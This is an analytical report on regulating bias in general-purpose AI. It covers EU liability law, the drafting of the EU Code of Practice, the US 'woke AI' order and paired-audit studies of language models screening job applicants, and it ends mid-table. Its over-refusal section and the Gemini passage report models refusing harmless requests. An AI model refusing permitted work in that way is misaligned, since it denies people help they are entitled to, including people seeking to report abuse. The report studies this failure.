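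The proposed directive was withdrawn and never became law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, with one Green member remarking that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house.

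The comparison is apt because the EU has extended the liability rules that cover exploding chargers to AI. The preamble to the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, who are liable without fault. The published law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under it, the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect exists if the claimant shows that it is likely.

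These provisions resemble much of what Fernandez asked for, but they do little about bias. The directive entitles people to compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or personal data files. Its preamble states that discrimination and privacy infringements should not by themselves trigger liability. A job applicant rejected by a biased résumé screener must therefore rely on other laws, such as those against employment discrimination. The law firm Covington & Burling notes that the AI Liability Directive would have applied to damage from discrimination.

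### From necessary duties to the main protection

The argument establishes only that if the first three steps hold for a particular risk, nobody but the developer can remove it, and some duty on developers is needed to ensure that they do. Gebru and colleagues themselves call for regulation throughout a product's life and accept that downstream companies should be responsible for the context in which they use a model.

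The conclusion that developers' duties are the *main* protection also requires that deployers, courts and the regulators of particular uses would prevent less harm, even if they had the information they now lack. This is another empirical claim, and it could be true for some harms but not others. If a model's bias means a group gets two fewer interviews per 100 applications, and an employer's rule against career breaks means the same group gets six fewer, removing the model's bias would leave three-quarters of the disadvantage in place. If the figures were reversed, the developer could remove most of the disadvantage.

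EU lawmakers have recently given deployers a larger part in correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that harmful bias can also result from deployers' actions. The Act originally allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the deployers of those systems, and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary. The law itself therefore caused some of the weakness described in step 3, and changing the law can reduce it.

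Fear of discrimination suits can also lead employers and vendors to demand better models. But that pressure depends on applicants discovering that software treated them unfairly and being able to prove it. Requiring developers to disclose information would make both easier, though most of the value would come from what applicants, employers and courts could then do with it.

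## The case for regulating uses and institutions

Many researchers accept that general-purpose models can contribute to discrimination but think lawmakers should focus on what happens outside the model. Some would regulate particular uses, such as hiring and lending, because employers and lenders make the decisions that deny applicants jobs or loans. Others, often called structural critics, trace unequal results to institutions that would produce them even if the model were unbiased.

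### Why regulate the use?

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with task-specific AI, which developers train to predict one kind of outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening differ technically, but they all help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise similar concerns about fairness and accountability, and lawmakers can write common rules for them.

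A general-purpose model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software. A story may be unsuitable for children, a contract may contain invented facts, and software may have security holes. A single rule for the model cannot account for most of what makes each use risky. Wang and colleagues argue that, in practice, regulators rely on technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. These are easy to measure but are little help in predicting whether an employer will reject people unfairly.

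General-purpose models are difficult to test for the same reason. Their developers have no single task or population to test against, whereas the developer of a loan tool can compare its predictions with the repayment records of the kind of borrower the lender serves. A vendor may also change a general-purpose model's behaviour later by fine-tuning it or rewriting its instructions.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

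1. Regulators should normally decide what to regulate by looking at what AI does and what follows from it, whatever the technology behind it.
2. They should use technical properties, such as computing power, to decide what the law covers only as a last resort.
3. They should study the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a harm, and strengthen whatever already blocks it.

They support the first with an example from farming. EU rules on genetically modified crops covered one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky. Similarly, a law that covered only the largest AI models could lead employers to use smaller ones that discriminate just as much.

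They set three conditions for the last resort: rules about uses must be impractical; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must exceed its costs. One candidate is a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people, which anyone can otherwise produce cheaply and in bulk. Discrimination in hiring would probably fail the first condition, since existing law covers employers' decisions. A chatbot that gives worse answers to speakers of one dialect is a less clear case, because no employer or agency has made a decision that a regulator could examine.

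Their example of a risk chain is the development of a biological weapon, which requires knowledge, materials and a laboratory. Even if AI supplies some of the knowledge, governments can still screen orders for the materials. In hiring, the chain might run from the job requirements through the screening software to the recruiter's decision, and a regulator could break it at the start by prohibiting requirements unrelated to the job.

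### The argument from unforeseeable uses

The law usually holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen. The developer of a task-specific tool often works with the customer and knows what the tool is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn how most customers use it. Wang and colleagues point out that even a developer who can predict the field in which a model will be used may be unable to predict particular outcomes. They compare such developers to the makers of telephones and laptops, who are not liable for crimes people plan with those devices.

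They also say that blame is hard to assign afterwards. Under American product law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. This rule works for a car's brakes, which an engineer can remove and examine. But once a vendor has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the vendor's contribution from the developer's, so lawsuits are likely to be longer and more expensive.

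Supporters of developers' duties could reply that a telephone only carries what callers say, whereas a language model writes the answer. A telephone that garbled the speech of people with a certain accent would be faulty no matter who bought it or what they discussed. Yang's finding that models reason less well in African American English describes a similar fault. Some uses are also easy to foresee. AI in recruitment has had years of publicity, so no large developer could be surprised that employers use its model to screen résumés.

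Wang and colleagues do not think developers should escape responsibility either. They note that developers control the core of the system, decide what to release, and have great market power because there are so few of them. The difficulty of foreseeing every use is therefore a better reason to limit the damages developers must pay than to excuse them from testing. Developers can check for known kinds of bias without being liable for everything their customers do.

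### Laws that depend on an intended purpose

Regulating by use is harder when a product has no particular use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the difficulty to European product safety law, which bases a product's requirements on its intended purpose. For example, geotextiles, which are permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground, must meet one standard if they are intended for roads and another if they are intended for dams.

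The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act applied this approach to high-risk AI. A system's purpose helped determine how accurate it had to be and which groups of people its training data had to represent. The developer of a general-purpose model could not meet these requirements because it did not know who the model would be used on. A school or local authority that wanted to use the model would have needed access to the training data, detailed technical information and probably the money to fine-tune the model. Boine and Rolnick predicted that such organisations would break the law, avoid general-purpose AI for sensitive work or, less likely, find the resources to comply.

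They were writing about drafts of the Act, and the final version addresses part of the problem by giving model providers their own duties. But their analysis also counts against relying on use-based rules alone. They argue that AI can also be dangerous outside sensitive settings, and cite ChatGPT's false claim that an American radio host had embezzled money and a companion chatbot, Replika, that encouraged a man who was planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Neither case involved an employer or public body using AI to make a decision, so a law that covered only such decisions would have missed both.

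Boine and Rolnick therefore want developers to do more, including publicly disclosing "hand patches", the quick fixes that stop a model from responding to particular prompts without correcting the underlying fault. They also want people harmed by AI to be able to file reports that lead to an investigation.

### The structural critique

Structural critics begin with the meaning of "bias". *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain who was harmed, how or why. Researchers used "racial bias" to describe both a model that associated African American names with unpleasant words and one that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns how people write about a group, and the second concerns how software treats what members of the group write. Blodgett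 and colleagues argue that calling either one bias is a moral judgement, which researchers should state and defend.

The research also focused on what was convenient to measure. Thirty of the papers gave unfair allocation of resources or opportunities as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers have since done many audits of hiring decisions, so those numbers are out of date.

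The more lasting part of the argument is about the society around the technology. Schools, landlords and courts penalised speakers of African American English long before language models existed. Blodgett and colleagues repeat an account of an Apple employee who asked why the company was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for its voice assistant but not African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". A better dataset would help the assistant understand more people, but it would not change the reasons those speakers had less money to spend. Relying on technical fixes also takes for granted that the system should exist and leaves decisions about it to technologists.

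Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, explains the critique by contrasting formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. A college that admits students strictly on grades and test scores satisfies it, but if Black applicants went to worse-funded schools, the college will reproduce that inequality. Substantive equality concerns the social hierarchy that put some applicants behind. Green derives two kinds of reform from substantive equality, one to reduce the inequalities that exist before a decision and the other to reduce the harm to people who get an unfavourable one.

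*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes how a chain of causes can produce injustice even though no one along it has done anything blameworthy or unlawful. Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016, which Narayanan discusses in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), may be an example. Amazon said that it had considered only cost and efficiency, but journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Narayanan suspects that the choice reflected residential segregation and differences in income, which Amazon did not create.

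### An unbiased model in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office pays a housing supplement to poor people who can produce payslips for the past 12 months. A general-purpose model reads each claim and recommends approval or refusal, and the office follows the recommendation. Two groups each have 1,000 claimants, all equally poor. In the first group, 900 have the payslips, but only 600 do in the second, because more of its members do casual work for cash.

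The model applies the rule wrongly in 2% of cases, regardless of the claimant's group or whether they have the payslips. The office therefore approves 884 claims from the first group and 596 from the second, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. A paired audit would find nothing wrong, because changing the name on a claim would not change the recommendation. If the developer eliminated the model's errors, approvals would rise to 900 and 600 and the gap would grow to 30 points, because the errors had let through more people without payslips in the second group than in the first.

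The error-free model would even pass both tests in the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in one Florida county who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk 1.9 times as often as white defendants. The tool's maker and several academics replied that Black and white defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend. As Green explains, computer scientists then showed that a tool can pass both tests only if its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The benefits office's model predicts perfectly, yet the office using it refuses 100 people in one group and 400 in the other who need the money just as much.

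The remedies are therefore outside the model. The government could make employers issue payslips, and the office could accept bank statements instead or keep paying people while they appeal. Claimants who do casual work could have warned the office about the rule if it had consulted them. Civil-rights law might also help, because Green describes American disparate-impact law as meant to stop neutral rules from disproportionately burdening historically marginalised groups. Lawmakers could go further and ban the use of AI to refuse benefits, but that would do little for the 400 if officials kept applying the same rule by hand.

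Appeals matter even when a model's errors are evenly spread. Hoffmann observes in *Where fairness fails* (2019) that better-off people are more likely to have the time and money to challenge a mistake. The Dutch prime minister and cabinet resigned in 2021 after a scandal over an automated system for detecting welfare fraud. Narayanan attributes such failures to a lack of procedural protections, since officials often relied on flawed data and gave the people they accused no chance to appeal. The Dutch case did not involve a general-purpose model, and it concerned false accusations, so it supports a right of appeal better than it supports changing unequal rules.

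Bail decisions in Kentucky provide closer support for the structural view. According to research that Narayanan quotes, a risk-assessment tool introduced there benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas, not because the tool was more biased than the judges. Within a county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An audit of the tool alone would not have revealed the difference between counties.

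### How supporters of developers' duties can respond

The benefits office example assumes an unbiased model, but real models may be biased. Suppose the model also misunderstood letters in the second group's dialect and refused another 60 eligible people. Even if the office accepted bank statements, it would still turn those people away. If hundreds of offices used the same model, the developer could correct the fault for all of them. Otherwise, each office would have to find the fault on its own and might lack the access to fix it.

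Institutional reform can take decades, and Narayanan reports that some people who work on algorithmic fairness see no reason to make marginalised communities wait while campaigners change public opinion. Narayanan considers acting before public opinion changes a poor strategy, because how far to correct for past injustice is a political choice, and technical fixes that the public has not accepted will meet resistance.

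Narayanan calls fairness fixes for hiring software "a bandage for a bandage", since the software itself distracts from a broken hiring process. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video, one tool gave the candidate a much higher score. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still be useless for predicting job performance. This suggests that developers should still have duties, including showing that their products work.

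Public pressure has also produced some improvements. Amazon abandoned a gender-biased résumé screener, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. Structural critics worry that small improvements like these delay deeper reform, but Narayanan acknowledges that this is hard to test.

### Where the two views disagree

People who want to regulate uses generally trust existing law to deal with discrimination once a regulator has identified the decision-maker, but Hoffmann trusts it less. Drawing on a 1978 article by legal scholar Alan Freeman, Hoffmann argues that American courts came to require a blameworthy perpetrator and a narrow chain of cause and effect, so the law could not address wider social conditions. In this view, looking for "bad data" or "bad algorithms" repeats the mistake. In the benefits office, no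 official is prejudiced, the rule is the same for everyone, and a different department deals with the employers who pay in cash. A regulator that checked only how the office used the model might therefore find nothing wrong.

Some structural critics judge the law less harshly. Green sees disparate-impact law as a partial expression of substantive equality, and Hoffmann accepts that rights and opportunities can be part of the solution. But even if a court struck down the payslip rule, the second group would still be in insecure work.

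Both sides can support bans, though for different reasons. Wang and colleagues consider a ban justified when a technology's harms clearly exceed its benefits, and give the arguments for banning facial recognition as an example. Structural critics are more likely to ask whether an institution should have the power the technology gives it. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) distinguishes a camera system that alerts police to a crime in progress from an algorithm that predicts crime from past records. Both may send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods, but the records are useful for prediction only because injustice has shaped where crime occurs. A regulator could use this distinction to allow the cameras and prohibit the predictions, but someone who objected to the policing itself might reject both.

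They also disagree about who should decide. Use-based regulation leaves most decisions to legislators, regulators and courts. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) calls the present arrangement undemocratic because people affected by an algorithm often do not know it exists, and proposes changing who holds power over such systems. Blodgett and colleagues want affected communities to take part in design and to have a say in whether a system is built at all. The positions can be combined, and Solon Barocas co-wrote both the Blodgett paper and the 2026 case for regulating uses.

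Narayanan thinks structural critics have too often limited themselves to blunt questions about which systems should exist. Narayanan would rather study how to design the whole organisation that makes the decisions. For instance, a benefits office could compare the value of a more accurate model with the value of spending the same money on payments to more people. Research Narayanan cites found that the payments do more good under certain conditions.

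## The case for narrower duties and lighter safeguards

Some people accept that developers should have legal duties but would reserve the heaviest for dangers that only the most advanced models create, such as help with building a biological weapon. This view shaped the European Union's rules. A separate argument, more prominent in American politics, is that safeguards against bias distort a model's answers, restrict speech and make products less useful. Someone can hold one of these views without the other. A European official could consider discrimination a grave harm but want employment law to deal with it. An American critic could object to bias safeguards even if no law requires them.

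### Why limit the heaviest duties to frontier dangers?

Under the AI Act, companies whose models have "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models create. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

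The experts responsible for the safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, because the Act's definition of systemic risk centres on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They said this in a July 2025 statement, which Zacherl (2025) published in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online guide by one of the vice-chairs. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

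There is a practical case for this limit. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may be the only company able to discover the danger before anyone exploits it. By contrast, an employer that rejects applicants unfairly is already subject to discrimination law. Regulators also have limited time. The experts wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and every extra risk in each company's assessment would give that unit more to check.

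Others who wanted lighter duties would have kept different risks. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts open models, argued in comments on the third draft of the Code that only one of the draft's four compulsory risks, cyberattacks, was concrete enough to measure. It thought the science on biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control was too unsettled for small developers to prove they had taken proper care, and suggested making these three risks optional until a later review. Its doubts about those dangers are less persuasive now that models are far more capable. But the objection does show a drawback of the frontier test, because bias in hiring is easier to measure than some of the compulsory risks.

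### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Code went through three drafts before the final version. Each draft listed risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model had to assess.

| Version | Published | Compulsory risks | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Six | Compulsory |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Five | Compulsory |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four | Optional |
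| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Four | An example to consider when listing possible risks |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" in its upper tier of risks, although Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, write that the draft made it optional. The draft's examples, which fitted hiring closely, were models used in high-stakes automated decisions and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products built with them. The draft did introduce a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy violations and surveillance. That tier also mentioned harm from "model malfunction or bias", which may explain Torchio and Goodger's reading.

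The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved non-discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Of the five risks that were compulsory in the second draft, only discrimination lost that status. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) is therefore correct to date the downgrade to the third draft.

The Center for Democracy and Technology objected even to the earlier wording. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) warned that the word "large-scale" might lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities. A fault that affected every speaker of a language with 50,000 speakers, for example, might not have counted. CDT also objected to the word "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to general-purpose models.

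The third draft required developers to define levels of severity for each compulsory risk, including one they would consider unacceptable. The downgrade made this optional for discrimination. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had selected, so a company that left out discrimination could also avoid an independent check on it.

### Three reasons for the change, and the replies

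One reason for narrower duties was to make compliance easier. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter signed by CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, quotes the code's drafters as wanting to build on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias altogether, so a code modelled on them would leave it out too.

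The drafters had some reason to worry about the burden, since companies could refuse to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to join, but the final Code offers less, because signing is not conclusive proof that a company has complied with the Act. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues instead conclude that the drafting was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They recount a workshop at which a participant spoke of cutting requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

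Another reason was that some harms arise from the finished system, not the model alone. The third draft described several downgraded risks as serious but "better addressed" by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, EU data protection law, and the EU's two main laws on large online platforms.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examined those laws and found gaps in each:

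- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require a vendor to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. A fault inside someone else's model may be beyond its reach.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
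- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful platforms, requires no such assessment.
- Data protection law covers personal data, and regulators were still working out how it applied to AI models.

CDT also noted that the draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in training data but not to share this with vendors. Vendors would have had to address bias without knowing what the developer had already checked.

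The drafters' second reason is more convincing for hiring than for a general chatbot that gives worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect. Hiring is a high-risk use in which vendors have their own duties. The chatbot may not count as high-risk, and its users would have much less protection if the developer did not assess the problem.

The drafters' third reason was legal. Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The drafters treated the link to high-impact capabilities as a separate condition that a risk must meet however many people it affects.

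Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staff member, argue that widespread adoption can make a risk systemic by itself. Their example is R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 took too little computing power to reach the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, partly because of its number of users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without addressing R1's bias, even though the number of people exposed to it would have been part of the reason for regulating the model.

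CDT's argument relies on Recital 110, a passage in the Act's preamble that gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that lawmakers took the recital almost entirely from an international code of conduct for advanced AI, under which developers should address bias.

The wording of Article 3 better supports the drafters' reading. It requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, and treats reach as one way for such a risk to have a significant impact. But lawmakers probably would not have mentioned discrimination in the recital if they had meant the definition to exclude it. A recital can guide how a court reads a law but cannot create duties by itself, so there is room for doubt about what the Act requires.

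Some of the critics' evidence also fits the drafters' reading. The joint letter quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on how well established biased outputs already were, but a harm known from older models is hard to describe as specific to the newest ones. CDT has a better answer in research suggesting that larger models can become more prejudiced against African American English even as they get better at understanding it. A bias that grows with capability could meet the drafters' test.

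### What the final Code requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' final safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) dropped the list for "potential consideration". It instead names five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under these it gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list the risks their model could pose, including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, concentration of power and intimate images made without consent.

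"Discriminatory bias" also appears in a list of possible sources of risk, alongside a model's tendency to make up facts. These sources are features of a model that could contribute to harm, so a developer might have to consider bias as part of another danger. For example, a model's assumptions about an ethnic group could make propaganda aimed at that group more effective.

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must still assess four dangers:

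- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The last of these includes exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. Propaganda aimed at a minority could therefore fall under a compulsory heading, but a biased résumé score would not, because the software is not designed to persuade anyone.

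The final text is stronger on discrimination than the third draft but weaker than the first two. Torchio and Goodger welcome the removal of the earlier ranking of risks and want the Commission's AI Office to add discrimination to the list in the Code's first appendix at the next review, due by 2027. That appendix already mentions discrimination as both a risk and a source of risk, but critics have not regained its earlier place among the risks that every signatory must assess.

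### How hiring bias could fall outside the duties

Suppose a developer is about to release an advanced model and expects vendors to use it for screening job applications. It could follow the Code's procedure and still decide that hiring bias is not a systemic risk:

1. **List the possible risks.** The developer must draw on the Code's examples, along with evidence about similar models. Audits have found unequal treatment in earlier models, so it puts hiring discrimination on the list.
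2. **Check the scale.** A systemic risk must be able to spread through the products built on the model and have a significant impact on the EU market. If dozens of vendors use the model to screen millions of applications, hiring bias could meet both conditions.
3. **Check the link to advanced capabilities.** The risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer points out that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names back in 2023, and that much weaker models can rank résumés. It concludes that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.
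4. **Remove it from the list.** The Code treats all these conditions as essential, so failing one is enough. The developer no longer has to write scenarios for hiring bias, run the Code's evaluations on it or decide how much of it is acceptable.

The amount of bias does not matter at the third step. A gap of 10 percentage points between two groups would fall outside the duties, just as a gap of 2 points would, if weaker models could produce the same gap.

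The developer would still have to explain its reasoning. Torchio and Goodger note that companies must document how they identified risks and publish summaries of their findings. The Code also requires signatories to interpret the appendix in good faith when in doubt, and the AI Office could reject the developer's explanation. The developer would have a weaker case if, for instance, its model could interview applicants, search their online histories and reject them without involving a recruiter, because discrimination by such a system might depend on abilities that earlier models lacked.

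If this assessment left out hiring bias, employers and vendors would still be bound by the laws that apply to them. But the Code would not require the developer to look for a fault that only the developer may be able to correct.

### The Gemini images

Much of the publicity for the argument against bias safeguards themselves came from Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked the chatbot for pictures of America's founders or German soldiers from 1943 received images that included Black and Asian people. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature and began restoring it that August with a newer image model.

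Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, described two faults in Gemini's image generator in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

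Critics took the images as proof that developers would sacrifice accuracy for diversity. The episode does show that a bias safeguard can produce falsehoods, and that a large company can release one without noticing the problem. But the tuning had a reasonable purpose, because an image generator without any correction may draw a man almost every time it is asked for "a doctor", a request with no single correct answer. Historical facts limit what an accurate image of a German soldier from 1943 can show. A developer could keep the correction for open-ended requests and turn it off for historical ones, although it would have to train the model to distinguish the two.

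Text models face the same difficulty. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on about 16,000 questions to see whether they recognised when groups should be treated differently. American law, for example, allows a synagogue to require that its rabbi be Jewish, so a model that calls all religious preferences in hiring illegal gives bad legal advice. The paper found that recognising such differences is a separate skill from avoiding stereotypes, and that common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at it. This is better evidence for the critics than the Gemini images, because it does not depend on one product's mistake. It also shows that developers could improve their safeguards by testing whether models wrongly treat groups the same, as well as whether they treat them unfairly.

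### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cited the Gemini images and set two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers.

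The order applies only to government purchases, but it could also affect the private market, because a developer may prefer to sell everyone the same model instead of maintaining a separate one for the government. Complying is also relatively easy. The order told officials to let vendors disclose any ideological judgements in documents such as the system prompt or the model's specifications, without handing over its parameters.

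In December 2025, the White House budget office issued detailed guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies also had to obtain basic documentation from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report answers that broke the principles. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Some of this documentation would also help an agency worried about discrimination, since it could ask how a vendor had tested its model and what instructions the model received.

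Another executive order that December applied similar reasoning to state laws. It criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination because the law could force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal rules against deception override state laws that require changes to truthful answers.

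This objection applies to some safeguards more than others. Stopping a résumé screener from changing an applicant's score when only the name changes does not suppress any truthful answer. The July order lists discrimination by race or sex among the faults it opposes, so it gives no reason to tolerate score gaps like this, whichever group they favour, including those that favoured Black applicants in tests of some newer models. The objection applies more if a developer adjusts scores until two groups receive the same number of interviews. Critics would call this a distortion, while supporters might see it as a correction for past disadvantage or for an unreliable test of ability.

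The neutrality principle has its own problems. The order treats "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as ideological concepts, but researchers use both terms to describe patterns they have tried to measure. A vendor that wants to keep a federal contract might train its model to avoid these subjects, which would also distort its answers. The principle is in tension with free speech too. The First Amendment restricts the US government, so a private developer does not violate it by making its model refuse a request. Government pressure on what a model may express is closer to the interference the amendment was written to prevent, although officials have more freedom when they choose what to buy.

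### Over-refusal

Safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) measured it with 250 safe prompts that looked like dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Some asked about discrimination, such as absurd rules barring one ethnic group from an everyday activity. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than half of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and more than a third without it. Much of the problem therefore came from the model's training, and a vendor could not fix that part by rewriting the system prompt.

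*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used about 80,000 prompts and found that models which rejected more of the truly harmful requests generally rejected more harmless ones too. This supports the claim that making models safer makes them less useful. However, the prompts were deliberately borderline, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

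Even a fairly accurate safeguard can make many mistakes if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10,000 requests mention a racial or religious group, and 100 of them seek abusive material. A filter that blocks 90% of the abusive requests and 5% of the others would correctly refuse 90 requests and wrongly refuse 495. About 85% of its refusals would be mistakes.

Developers can reduce these mistakes without allowing more abuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers described training models to judge whether their answer would be safe, instead of deciding whether to refuse based on the request alone. A model trained this way can explain the history of a racist slogan while declining to write a new one. The researchers found that the method improved safety and helpfulness, especially for requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

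Over-refusal can also do the most harm to the people a safeguard is supposed to protect. A tenant who wants help reporting a landlord's racist abuse may have to quote the abuse, and a filter that reacts to individual words could block the complaint.

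## Do current models treat people differently by name?

Economists developed the paired audit to study human employers. A company's hiring records may show that it interviews fewer Black applicants, but those applicants may also differ from others in experience or education. In a paired audit, researchers write pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, so any consistent difference in the replies must come from something the name conveys. Researchers can also use this method on language models, testing tens of thousands of pairs without sending applications to employers.

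### The human baseline

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fake résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by an average of 2.1 percentage points, though *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives this gap as 1.6 points.

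The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so an applicant could avoid much of the discrimination by applying elsewhere. Men and women had the same chance of contact on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

### Fourteen models in place of employers

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan, adapted this design for language models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed.

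Gao and colleagues prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They submitted each application separately, so the model never compared the two. They also set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which removes most of the randomness.

They tested 14 models from eight developers. The table shows eight of them, with gaps in percentage points.

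| Model | Year | Share advanced in race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 0.61 in favour of Black names | 1.85 in favour of women |
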